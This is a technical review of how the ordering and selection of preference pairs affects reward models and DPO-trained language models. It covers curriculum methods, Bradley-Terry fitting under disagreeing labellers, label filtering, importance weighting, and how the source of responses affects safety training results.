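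The order of training examples can matter for language models. They are often trained on their preference data only once or twice, and their features change during training, so early examples can affect what a model learns from later ones. Order shouldn't matter in the simplest case, a reward model with fixed features. Such a model has one best set of weights for a given set of noisy labels, and training with small enough steps will reach those weights in any order if it goes on long enough.

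### What counts as difficult

The measure of a comparison's difficulty that takes the least computation is the gap between the grades a judge gave the two responses. A pair counts as difficult when the gap is small. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the grades that come with UltraFeedback, so sorting the pairs takes no extra computation.

Other measures depend on a model. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) subtracts the reward for a wrong reasoning step from the reward for a correct one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how clearly the model prefers a safe response to an unsafe one before safety training, and puts the pairs with the clearest preference first. The pairs where the model prefers the unsafe response therefore come last, although it most needs to learn from them. A developer can also have a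 model judge each pair several times and count its errors.

These measures of difficulty can conflict. A pair with a short correct answer and a long wrong one is easy when judged by the gap between their grades, but hard for a model that tends to score long answers higher.

Developers can also create comparisons of a chosen difficulty. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) has a model write a good, a middling and a bad response to the same prompt. Comparing the good response with the bad one is easy, and any pair that includes the middling response is harder. No one has to label these pairs because the instructions to the model already determine which response should be better.

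Instruction data has no second response to compare, so difficulty has to be measured from the problem or from the model's attempts at it. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses ten measures for mathematics problems. A large model counts the reasoning steps and rates the notation and the wording. The model to be trained also attempts each problem repeatedly, which gives the share of attempts that succeed, p, and their variability, p(1 − p), which is highest when half succeed. The other measures come from the probabilities this model assigns to the words of its own solutions. One example is perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to its own words.

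### Curry-DPO and the moving reference

Pattnaik and colleagues introduced the best-known curriculum for comparisons, Curry-DPO, in 2024. It starts from four graded responses to each prompt. The policy trains first on pairs of the best and worst responses, then on the best and third best, and then on the best and second best. If the grades are 9, 7, 6 and 3, the gaps between the paired responses are 6, then 3, then 2.

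Curry-DPO ranks pairs only within a prompt. If a prompt's four responses have grades of 9, 9, 8 and 8, its "easy" pair has a gap of only 1, which can be smaller than the gap of another prompt's hardest pair. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* avoids this problem by ranking all pairs in the dataset on one scale. Later variants of Curry-DPO order pairs by the difficulty of the prompt as well as the gap between grades.

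Curry-DPO changes more than the order. It gets three pairs from each prompt where ordinary DPO usually takes one, and the policy from each stage becomes the reference model for the next. Updating the reference weakens the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. If each stage reached the best policy for the same reward r, then

after one stage: π₁ ∝ π₀ exp(r/β)

after three stages: π₃ ∝ π₀ exp(3r/β)

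Three stages with penalty strength β would thus give the same result as one stage with strength β/3. Real stages use different pairs and stop early, so the match isn't exact, but a one-stage baseline with the same β is still more constrained than the three-stage run. To isolate the effect of order, a baseline needs the same pairs, number of updates and changes of reference model, with the pairs shuffled across the stages.

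### Sorting the same pairs

Pang and colleagues come closer to such a test. They train Llama 3 8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, once in random order and once from large gaps to small ones, and report that sorting gives better results on AlpacaEval 2. They then compare three ways to handle the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps, about 12 percent of the data, which come last: continuing with DPO, skipping them, or training the policy to imitate the preferred response and ignore the rejected one. Imitation works best. They suggest this is because DPO on two very similar responses often lowers the probability of both, while imitation can't lower the probability of the preferred one.

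The full method, MixDPO, reaches a length-controlled win rate of 14.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4 percent for ordinary DPO. But on Arena-Hard it scores 16.6, below ordinary DPO's 20.4, so whether it is an improvement depends on the test. Another team trained and released the DPO model used in the comparison, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

The gain depends heavily on how many pairs the policy imitates. With 18,653 pairs instead of 7,387, the AlpacaEval 2 result falls to 6.5 percent, below ordinary DPO. With 30,653 pairs it falls to 3.8 percent, almost the same as before preference training, so this last phase can evidently undo what the model learned from the sorted pairs.

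Sorting training pairs from easy to hard can have nearly the same effect as dropping the hardest ones, even when the sorted and shuffled runs use the same pairs. Training runs usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, over time. If it falls in a straight line to zero, the hardest 12 percent of pairs get about 12 percent of the total learning rate in random order. If they come last, they get only 0.12², or about 1.4 percent, so the model learns very little from them.

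Dropping the difficult pairs may work just as well as sorting them, since Gao and colleagues gained little from sorting once they had removed the difficult half of UltraFeedback. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* also discards every pair that the model ranks wrongly, then sorts the rest into four groups. Isolating the effect of order therefore requires comparing different orders of the retained pairs.

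### Twenty orders of the same mathematics problems

Jia and colleagues ran the broadest test on instruction data. They fine-tuned three base models on the same 20,000 worked answers, sorted in ascending and descending order by each of the ten measures, and compared the results with a shuffled run. The table shows the models' average scores on five mathematics tests, in percent.

| Model | Shuffled | Average of 20 orders | Worst order | Best order |
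|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 47.0 | 48.3 | 44.3 | 51.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.7 | 47.9 | 43.1 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 | 51.0 | 45.8 | 54.3 |

Of the 60 sorted runs, 40 did better than the shuffled run for the same model, but on average by only 0.6 points. Each test has 512 problems, which alone gives these averages a standard error of about 0.9 points. Each model also has only one shuffled run, so the results don't show how much a second shuffle would have differed.

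Sorting problems by the model's confidence in its own words beat the shuffled run for all three models, whether training started with the problems where confidence was highest or lowest. The reasons usually given for curricula can't explain why both orders helped. The shuffled runs may have scored slightly low by chance.

Only 11 of the 24 runs that ordered examples by the difficulty of the problem beat shuffling on the five-test average, although Jia and colleagues write that such curricula consistently do. Starting with the problems that need the most reasoning steps was the best of all twenty orders for Mistral and Llama, scoring more than 3 points above their shuffled runs. The same order added nothing for Gemma, which a developer could not have known without trying it.

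The case for ordering examples by the model's own uncertainty is better. Two of the ten measures use perplexity and two use entropy. With the most predictable problems first, all four beat the shuffled run for every model, by 1.3 points on average. With the order reversed, the average gain was 0.1. This fits the usual argument for starting with easy examples, but the twelve comparisons share three baselines, so they are much weaker evidence than twelve independent tests would be.

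*Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), which trains a model to design neural networks, comes close to a null result. With the same five training steps in random order, the best score matched or exceeded the curriculum's at three steps. The curriculum was clearly ahead at one, by 0.322 to 0.258. The curriculum was also steadier, and at that step its average over all passes through the data was 0.215, compared with 0.142 for the random order. This steadiness would help a developer who uses the last checkpoint more than one who tests every checkpoint and keeps the best. The random order was run only once.

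Some comparisons are cleaner in pretraining, where a model learns to predict ordinary text. *What Should Data Teach?* (2026) tested three orders of the same selected warm-up data and got perplexities of 7.67, 7.69 and 7.70, where lower is better. The order with the best overall perplexity had the worst of the three on web text.

*Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) found a larger effect. In three of its curricula, the model performed best before it reached the most difficult text. The researchers shuffled the text used up to that point and trained again. This beat training on all the text in random order, so leaving out the difficult text helped by itself. Training on the same subset in its original order did better still, but that comparison probably overstates the benefit of ordering. The researchers had picked the three curricula for their strong early results, and they cut the data where the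 ordered run peaked without choosing a stopping point to suit the shuffled run.

### When one stage makes the next possible

Order matters more in reinforcement learning, because the policy learns only from responses it generates. If it never generates a response that the reward model scores highly, training has nothing to reinforce. An earlier training stage can make such responses more likely.

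*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) tests whether order matters using reward models for different users. Its method, CurriPO, trains a policy for one user after another, each time starting from the previous checkpoint, until it reaches a user whose preferences are hard to satisfy directly. A control with the same intermediate users, number of stages and training budget per stage, but in random order, did worse in every case. This is the strongest evidence here that order can matter by itself, although CurriPO orders whole training objectives rather than individual comparisons.

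A reward model can be trained in stages too. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, train one that writes out the differences between two responses, turns the important ones into criteria, applies them and picks the better response. In the first stage, it learns this procedure by imitating 50,000 examples of such judgements. The researchers then have it judge each remaining pair eight times and keep the pairs it gets right between two and six times. They use 5,000 of these "boundary" pairs for reinforcement learning.

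The reason for the filter lies in how this kind of training, called GRPO, turns rewards into updates. The model writes eight judgements of a pair, and each gets

advantage = (its reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Training makes judgements with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a right judgement gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If two of eight judgements are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right judgement has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the computing time spent on them.

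Pairs with one or seven right verdicts out of eight would still give some signal, but less reliably. If the model gets a pair right one time in eight, a new set of eight verdicts will be all wrong about a third of the time, compared with a tenth of the time if it gets the pair right one time in four.

In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a right answer before it can learn from it, which is why the imitation stage comes first. In ordinary reward-model training, by contrast, the label supplies the right answer, so a pair that the model confidently gets wrong produces the largest update.

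The case for dropping pairs the model always judges correctly is weaker in this system. Chen and colleagues give wrong verdicts zero reward and multiply the reward for a right verdict by a score for how well the stated differences match reference evidence. Eight right verdicts on the same pair can therefore earn different rewards and still teach the model which reasons are better.

The model may also be unable to learn from a boundary pair. If two poems are equally good and the model picks a winner at random eight times, there is a 93 percent chance that it will agree with the label two to six times. The filter would then keep the pair, although its label is arbitrary. The filter does remove many wrongly labelled pairs, because a model that judges them well will disagree with the label nearly every time.

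The finished 8-billion-parameter model averages 81.1 percent on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two tests of reward models, compared with 79.6 for GPT-4o. Its score reflects the combined effect of the written comparisons, the evidence score and both stages of training. Measuring how much the boundary pairs contributed would require a second run of the same length on 5,000 pairs drawn at random from the same remainder.

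## Can selection change what is learned even with unlimited labels?

Even with unlimited labels, selection can change what a reward model learns if people disagree in ways that no single set of scores can reproduce. The fitted scores are then a compromise, and the selection rule determines which comparisons they fit best. If one set of scores describes everyone, choosing pairs changes only how quickly the reward model learns those scores, as long as the rule doesn't keep or discard a comparison based on its own label.

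Both results follow from one equation. Let p_ij be the share of people who prefer response i to response j, w_ij the share of labels spent on that pair, and r_i the score of response i. With unlimited labels, the Bradley-Terry loss reaches its minimum when, for every response i,

sum over j of w_ij × (p_ij − σ(r_i − r_j)) = 0

Here σ is the logistic function, and the bracket is the difference between how often i actually beats j and how often the scores predict it will. The condition allows errors on individual pairs, provided that the errors across all of i's pairs cancel out when weighted by how many labels each pair gets.

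### When selection affects only speed

Suppose true scores exist and everyone chooses according to them. Setting r to those scores makes every bracket zero, so the weights w drop out. No other scores fit as well, as long as the selected pairs link all the responses, directly or through other responses. If a rule compares short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones, no number of labels will show which kind people prefer.

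Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, work out how the choice of pairs affects the error. They treat the comparisons as an electrical network in which each label is a one-ohm resistor. The error in the estimated gap between two responses depends mainly on the resistance between them. One hundred labels on the same pair act in parallel and give a resistance of 0.01 ohms. If two responses are linked only by a chain of three pairs with 100 labels each, the resistance is 0.03 ohms. For evenly matched responses, the standard error is about twice the square root of the resistance. It is 0.2 for the direct pair and 0.35 for the chain, and both shrink to zero as labels accumulate.

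This result still holds when the selection rule uses earlier labels. The probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the labels and the probabilities of the rule's choices. Given the labels collected so far, the rule's choices don't depend on the true scores, so their probabilities don't affect which scores fit best. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The site uses past votes to decide which models to show. Ordinary confidence intervals may still be wrong for data collected this way.

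DPO needs a further condition, because it fits the policy itself to the labels. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO's result can depend on how many labels each pair gets, even if everyone shares the same true rewards. In the paper's example, three responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the policy has a single adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter makes the second response more likely and the best one less likely. If nearly all the labels compare the second response with the third, training raises the parameter. The policy then ranks the second response above the best one, and its average reward falls below that of the starting model. With equal numbers of labels on all three pairs, training lowers the parameter and the policy ranks the best response first.

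A real policy has billions of parameters, but there are far more possible responses than that, so Gopalan and colleagues expect this mismatch to be typical. Training a separate reward model and then optimising the policy against it can't reduce the average reward in this way.

### When people rank the responses differently

Suppose users can get a short answer (A), a detailed answer (B) or a clarifying question (C). Forty percent of users prefer them in the order A, B, C, 35 percent in the order B, C, A, and 25 percent in the order C, A, B. A then beats B 65 percent of the time, B beats C 75 percent of the time, and C beats A 60 percent of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A.

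The fitting condition gives a different order for each choice of pairs:

| Pairs labelled | Fitted order | Prediction for the missing pair | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally | B, A, C | – | – |
| A–B and A–C | C, A, B | C beats B, 74% | 25% |
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | A beats C, 85% | 40% |
| B–C and A–C | B, C, A | B beats A, 82% | 35% |

The second row uses the two most contested pairs, the ones closest to an even split. It reverses the order from equal labelling. Both gaps are correct, 0.41 between C and A and 0.62 between A and B. The mistake comes from adding them to predict the comparison between C and B, which nobody labelled.

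More labels on the same two pairs can't reveal the mistake, because the scores already fit those pairs perfectly. A test set chosen by the same rule wouldn't reveal it either. Labelling all three pairs equally gives a worse fit, with scores of about 0.07, 0.13 and −0.20 for A, B and C. The shares these scores predict are off by about 17 percentage points on every pair, so a developer would at least see that something is wrong.

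A rule based on the model's own predictions can stop selecting a pair without anyone intending it. Suppose entropy sampling takes over after each pair has 100 labels, with no sampling noise. The fitted model gives A a 48 percent chance of being preferred to B. This is the prediction closest to even, so the rule selects A–B. After another 100 labels on that pair, the model predicts 55 percent for both A over B and B over C, and 60 percent for A over C. The rule then alternates between A–B and B–C and never returns to A–C, where 60 percent of people actually prefer C. As labels accumulate, the model becomes increasingly confident that people prefer A to C.

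The problem can occur without a cycle. Suppose 45 percent of people rank three responses A > B > C, 15 percent rank them A > C > B, 30 percent C > A > B, and 10 percent B > C > A. A beats B 90 percent of the time, A beats C 60 percent of the time, and B beats C 55 percent of the time, so the majority order is A > B > C. If a developer labels only A–B and A–C, the fitted model predicts that C beats B 86 percent of the time. Curry-DPO's pairs follow this pattern because each includes the best response to its prompt.

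Labelling all pairs equally also puts C above B here, though by less, with a predicted share of 57 percent. Labelling only A–B and B–C gives the majority order. Random selection is therefore not a neutral standard for judging the other orders.

### What equal labelling measures

With equal weights, the fitted scores make each response's total predicted wins against all the others equal its real wins. The predicted total rises with the response's own score, along the same curve for every response, so a response with more real wins must have a higher score. This gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average share of wins. In the first example, B wins 55 percent of its comparisons on average, A 52.5 percent and C 42.5 percent.

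Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for any "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or the labelling instructions. If half the labels in a dataset reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, the reward model receives only the responses and has to combine the two aims. On a set of prompts designed to defeat safety training, a model trained on both halves preferred the unsafe answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 4 percent for one trained only on the harmlessness labels.

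Siththaranjan and colleagues show that equal labelling ranks responses by their average value to people if the variation between people is independent and has the same distribution for every response. Disagreement can distort the order when some responses divide people much more than others. In their example, most students using a college-admissions chatbot are wealthy and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Mentioning the grants helps a few students greatly and mildly inconveniences the rest, but a response that mentions them loses most comparisons.

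Even when the majority and the average agree, the Borda order can differ from both. In another of their examples, response X has a value of 10 for 60 percent of people and 0 for the rest. Y has a value of 3 for 90 percent and 1 for the rest, and Z has a value of 2 for everyone. X has by far the highest average value and beats each of the others 60 percent of the time. But Y beats Z 90 percent of the time, so it wins 65 percent of its comparisons overall and gets the highest Borda score. Labelling only the X–Y and Y–Z pairs would put X first.

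Even unlimited labels on every pair wouldn't show which response has the higher average value. Suppose half of people gain 3 from switching to a new response and half lose 1. The vote is 50–50, just as it would be if half gained 1 and half lost 3. The average value rises by 1 in the first case and falls by 1 in the second, but a simple choice between the two responses can't distinguish them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooled comparisons estimate a score that depends partly on how the developer sampled the pairs, rather than a neutral human preference.

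### Which opponents a response faces

Developers rarely label all pairs equally. If they draw the two responses independently from some distribution, the learned order follows each response's win rate against a random opponent from that distribution. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups who disagree strongly about responses 1 and 2, and a third response that both groups find middling. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2 to 4 percent reverses DPO's ranking of responses 1 and 2. Those two are almost tied, at 49.8 to 50.2 percent, so the scores barely change.

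Shirali and colleagues also use a real survey, in which the Pew Research Center asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others favoured each of the four answers. With equal sampling, the third answer won the Borda count, although each group ranked it only second or third. Moving 20 percent of the sampling probability to other answers changed the winner. The average reward, which doesn't depend on sampling, was highest for "not at all likely".

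Near-copies of a response have a similar effect. In the first example above, suppose the pool also contains B′, a lightly reworded version of B, and the developer labels all six pairs equally. A now faces two opponents that it beats 65 percent of the time, so its win rate rises to 57 percent. B wins half its comparisons with B′, and its win rate falls to 53 percent. A therefore ranks first, although B did before the copy was added. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit does not protect against such copies and propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others.

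This theory doesn't cover selection rules that choose pairs jointly, as most active rules do. Under those rules, the weight on A–B is not the product of a weight for A and a weight for B, so each response can be compared with a different mix of others, and their win rates are no longer comparable. In the fit to the two most contested pairs, C ranks first after being compared only with A, and B ranks last even though it usually beats C, because the fit leaves out that pair.

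### How much value a bad choice of pairs can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far a trained policy falls short by dividing the best average value a policy could give users by the average value the trained policy gives them. They assume that each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with that person's own scores. They prove that, for RLHF and DPO, some populations and pair distributions make this ratio arbitrarily large, even though every pair has some chance of being selected.

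In a related construction, most comparisons involve a popular response C, and almost none compare A with B. No scores fit all three pairs, so the reward model fits the comparisons with C well and gets the comparison between A and B wrong. The starting policy almost never writes C, and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevents the trained policy from learning to write it. The trained policy therefore has to choose between A and B, the pair the reward model gets wrong.

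These are worst cases, built to cause as much harm as possible, and they require the compared responses to differ greatly from those the starting policy usually produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be when the compared responses follow the starting policy's distribution. Pairs sampled at random from the starting policy follow it, but actively selected pairs may not.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids the dependence on pair counts by dropping the scores. It estimates each pair's win rate separately and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the first example, with no penalty for leaving the starting policy, the solution gives A 50 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 30 percent. Always giving any one of the three responses would only tie with this mixture. The solution depends only on the three win rates, so an uneven spread of labels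 doesn't change it, provided each pair gets enough of them.

Gölz and colleagues prove a limit on how much value this method can lose. If people choose their least valued response over their most valued one 1 percent of the time, the best possible average value is at most about 2.3 times what the method achieves. But the method needs an estimate for every pair, so it can't make up for a comparison that a selection rule never selects.

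### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

Under Luce's choice axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. This implies that odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A should beat C by 6 to 1. Giving each response a single Bradley-Terry score relies on this product rule. Bakshi and colleagues tested the rule on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes.

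Bakshi and colleagues found that the rule fails for related models. Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3 percent. To measure the effect across models, they let the weight of the score gap depend on how two models are related. Compared with unrelated models, the gap counted 1.37 times as much between versions of one model, 1.26 times between sizes of one generation and 1.12 times between other models from the same lab. With a factor of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70 percent becomes 76 percent. One explanation is that similar answers share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so people judge them on the few details that differ.

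The estimated gap between two related models therefore depends on whether the selection rule has people compare them directly. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes put the estimated win rate within 3 percentage points of the truth. When the votes only compared the two models with other opponents, an error of about 2.5 points remained no matter how many votes were collected.

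This failure of the Bradley-Terry model had little effect on the leaderboard. Correcting for it changed models' scores by an average of 2.2 points on the site's Elo scale and left their order almost unchanged, mainly because about 89 percent of the votes were between unrelated models. Gölz and colleagues had worried that showing new and highly ranked models more often could distort the site's ranking badly. Bakshi and colleagues don't test this directly, since they look only at related models.

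Votes between two answers test only the product rule, so Bakshi and colleagues tested Luce's axiom itself by having four language-model judges choose among three answers. When the answers came from three unrelated models, A, B and C, replacing C's answer with one from a close relative of A raised the odds of a judge choosing B's answer over A's by about 10 percent, whereas the axiom predicts no change. Within individual prompts, the average increase was only about 3 percent and could be due to chance, so part of the effect probably arises because related models do well and badly on the same prompts.

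That matters for reward models. They score individual answers to a given prompt, rather than a model's answers across all prompts. On-policy collection compares two answers from the same policy, which are about as closely related as two answers can be. In one set of human judgements of summaries, the gap between summaries from the same policy counted 1.17 times as much as other gaps, but the effect wasn't clear in the training portion alone. Bakshi and colleagues therefore treat a similar failure in reward models as a hypothesis.

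### Keeping comparisons because of their labels

Filtering on the labels biases even a correct model. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer response A to response B, three people label the pair, and the developer keeps it only if all three agree. All three pick A with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and B with probability 0.3³ = 0.027, so about 93 percent of the kept labels favour A, rather than 70 percent.

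The filter cubes the odds for every pair, which triples the fitted score gap. In this example, the odds go from 0.7/0.3 to (0.7/0.3)³ and the gap from 0.85 to 2.54. If one set of scores describes everyone, the order of the responses stays the same, but the policy trains on rewards three times too large, which has the same effect as cutting the penalty for moving away from the starting model to a third. If the developer filters only the safety comparisons, their gaps triple while all the others stay the same, and the reward model gives safety more weight relative to everything else than people do.

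Majority voting has a milder version of the same effect. With three labellers, the majority picks the preferred response 78 percent of the time, which raises the gap from 0.85 to 1.29. The majority label is more likely to be right, but the model should not treat it as one person's choice. Keeping the three labels separate avoids the bias.

Keeping only the labels that match a reward model's ranking is more drastic, because all the remaining labels on a pair then favour the same response. The best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores becomes infinite, and only early stopping or a penalty on large scores keeps the learned gap finite. If the reward model wrongly gives the higher score to the response that 30 percent of people chose, the filter removes everyone else's labels and makes the minority view look unanimous. Djuhera and colleagues used a filter of this kind, which can't distinguish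 a labelling error from a minority preference.

### Weighting the labels back

If a developer knows how likely the rule was to select each pair, importance weighting can undo the effect of selection. Each label's loss gets a weight of

weight = target probability of the pair ÷ probability that the rule selected it

Suppose that in the first example, 45 percent of the labels go to A–B, 45 percent to A–C and 10 percent to B–C. Without weights, the fitted order is C, A, B, so giving B–C a small share of the labels isn't enough to correct it. Weighting the labels to match equal labelling gives each label on A–B or A–C a weight of 0.74 and each label on B–C a weight of 3.33. The weighted fit gives B, A, C, the same order as equal labelling.

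The correction usually reduces precision because a few heavily weighted labels have a large influence. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of equally weighted labels is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In this example, 10,000 labels are about as informative as 6,200 equally weighted ones. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) also lists this extra variance as a drawback of importance weighting.

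Weighting can't help with a pair that the rule never selects, because there is no label to weight. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, calculate that the estimated loss is then too low by the total loss on the ignored examples, divided by the size of the pool. Many active rules have this problem because they always take the highest-scoring candidate, so every other candidate has a selection probability of zero.

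Farquhar and colleagues suggest selecting at random a small share of the time, or turning the rule's scores into probabilities so that every candidate has some chance. They also adjust the weights for the fact that a rule normally draws each example from the pool only once. The label collected at step m gets the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

where N is the size of the pool, M the total number of labels and q the probability with which the rule picked that example. Under random selection, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1.

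Choosing a small share of pairs at random makes the correction possible, but full correction can remove most of the benefit of selection. Asghari and colleagues choose one of 120 pairs for each prompt. If they picked the pair at random 10 percent of the time and followed their rule otherwise, a pair the rule didn't favour would have a 1 in 1,200 chance of being selected. To count all 120 pairs equally, the correction would give that pair's label a weight of 10 and a label on the rule's favourite a weight of about 0.009. The corrected fit would then depend almost entirely on the random tenth of the labels.

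Correction doesn't always give a better model, either. Farquhar and colleagues found that it helped in linear regression but was often useless or harmful when training neural networks. A flexible network's training loss tends to be too low an estimate of its true loss because the network has partly memorised its training data. Active selection picks difficult examples, which pushes the estimate up. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that the two errors partly cancel, so removing only one may not help. But memorisation should matter less as labels accumulate, while the distortion from disagreement between people remains.

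The developer also has to choose the target, which the mathematics doesn't determine. Equal weights give the Borda order, including its oddities. Weighting each pair of response types by how often the policy has to choose between them would make the scores most accurate where the policy uses them.

Labels on randomly chosen pairs can also be used to test the scores, which takes far fewer labels than fully correcting them. In the example where the developer labelled only the two most contested pairs, the scores predict that about 5 of 20 people will prefer B to C, when about 15 actually would.

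## Which preferences has selection strengthened or lost in practice?

Selection has measurably changed what models learn, both when developers generate the responses that people compare and when they decide which labels to keep or change. Models trained on ordinary candidate responses failed to learn traditional values, even when the labeller consistently favoured those values. Reversing 1,000 labels in another dataset raised a reward model's score on a safety test from 9 to 46 percent. The evidence on adaptive questions is weaker because it comes from simulations. The best-known evidence on the effect of who chooses to give feedback is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, which doesn't separate the possible causes.

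### Responses that nobody gets to compare

People can only express preferences among the responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared what people want with what models offer. The polling company YouGov asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among four answers to everyday requests. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B.

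The main analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both. When 21 models answered in English, their answers fell almost entirely on the secular, self-expressive side. Only 41 percent of people scored at least as far toward both the secular and self-expressive ends as the lowest-scoring model answers.

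Drawing several responses from the same model doesn't solve this. On average, a set of four included at least one traditional answer only 15 percent of the time. If each of those sets has exactly one, a random pair from the set includes it half the time, so only about 750 of 10,000 labelled pairs would let people choose or reject a traditional answer. An active rule could pick such pairs more often, but 85 percent of the sets would still contain none.

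Random and active selection both inherit the bias of the pool they draw from, and neither can supply a kind of response the pool lacks. It is fair to object to treating random selection as neutral, but active selection can add further bias. A random sample has the advantage of resembling the pool on average, so a developer who knows what the pool lacks also knows what the labels lack.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues ask one model for four responses at once and instruct it to make them represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of that kind less likely. The method raised the share of response sets with a traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with a survival answer from 30 to 53 percent.

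They then tested whether models could learn the missing values. GPT-4o labelled responses to the PRISM prompts, always favouring one chosen value. Models fine-tuned on repeated samples from Llama 3.3 70B beat the original model on that value in only about half of comparisons, roughly what chance would give. Training on PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 different models, did little better. Training on the deliberately different responses raised win rates to around 70 to 90 percent. The labeller was the same each time, so the improvement came from the responses. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the test shows that a model can learn a consistently expressed value, but not how it would balance the values of a real population.

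Real labels show a similar effect. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network to break the difference between two responses into a few features, which a language model then describes in words. It estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when length is held constant. Participants in PRISM and in Community Alignment, the dataset Zhang and colleagues collected with their new method, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. The responses in PRISM differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with a topic such as abortion at all, while those in Community Alignment differed more in what they recommended.

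Forced variety could also mislead a reward model, however. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability won 34 percentage points less often. The annotators were probably not hostile to sustainability, since 75 percent of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues examined examples and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. The instruction to write diverse responses may have introduced it. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalise sustainability even when a user asks about it, so developers should check candidate responses for relevance as well as variety.

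### Pairs that give away the preferred answer

Using several models to write the responses can also make the two responses in a pair too easy to tell apart. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on responses to the same 10,000 safety prompts, varying only the source of the responses and the method for choosing the preferred one. They then tested each model on 100 harmful requests.

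The table gives percentages averaged over the six models. The first results column is the share of answers that GPT-4o judged to be as harmful as possible, and the second is the share that lack a standard refusal phrase.

| Preferred and rejected responses | Most harmful rating | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen answer and the model's own | 57 | 86 |
| GPT-4o's answer and the model's own | 54 | 77 |
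| Larger model's answer and the model's own | 55 | 85 |
| Best and worst from six similar-sized models | 28 | 63 |
| Best and worst from eleven models | 22 | 36 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26 | 74 |
| Best and worst of the model's own | 14 | 54 |

Similar changes in the source of the responses made almost no difference on tests of general knowledge and common sense, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

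Wang and colleagues think the models learned to recognise a style. A simple linear classifier could distinguish GPT-4o's answers from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on those pairs fell to nearly zero within a few steps. If the policy can predict the preferred answer with near certainty from style alone, further labels barely change the policy, so it learns little about what makes an answer safe.

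Three tests failed to identify the cue, however. Matching the average length of the two answers lowered one model's rate of harmful answers only from 51 to 49 percent. Removing formatting marks raised it to 60 percent, and matching the answers' relevance gave 53 percent. The style-based explanation is plausible, but these tests don't confirm it.

The labelling method may matter more than the mix of sources. In the first three rows, the outside answer always counts as preferred, without a check that it is safer. The model was therefore trained against its own answer even when that answer was a proper refusal and the outside one was not. When a reward model scored answers from all eleven models instead, the harmful rate fell to 22 percent, close to the 14 percent for single-source pairs. By the refusal-phrase measure, the eleven-model pool did best, so the conclusion that a model learns safety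 best from its own answers depends on the measure.

Geng and colleagues had good results on general tests when they always preferred the larger model's answer, but safety pairs are worth judging individually. A developer can also train a simple classifier on the pairs before training the policy. If the classifier separates preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly, the policy may learn the same shortcut. Very poor separation isn't ideal either, because the two answers may hardly differ in safety. Wang and colleagues found the lowest rates of harmful answers at moderate separation.

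### Questions that depend on earlier answers

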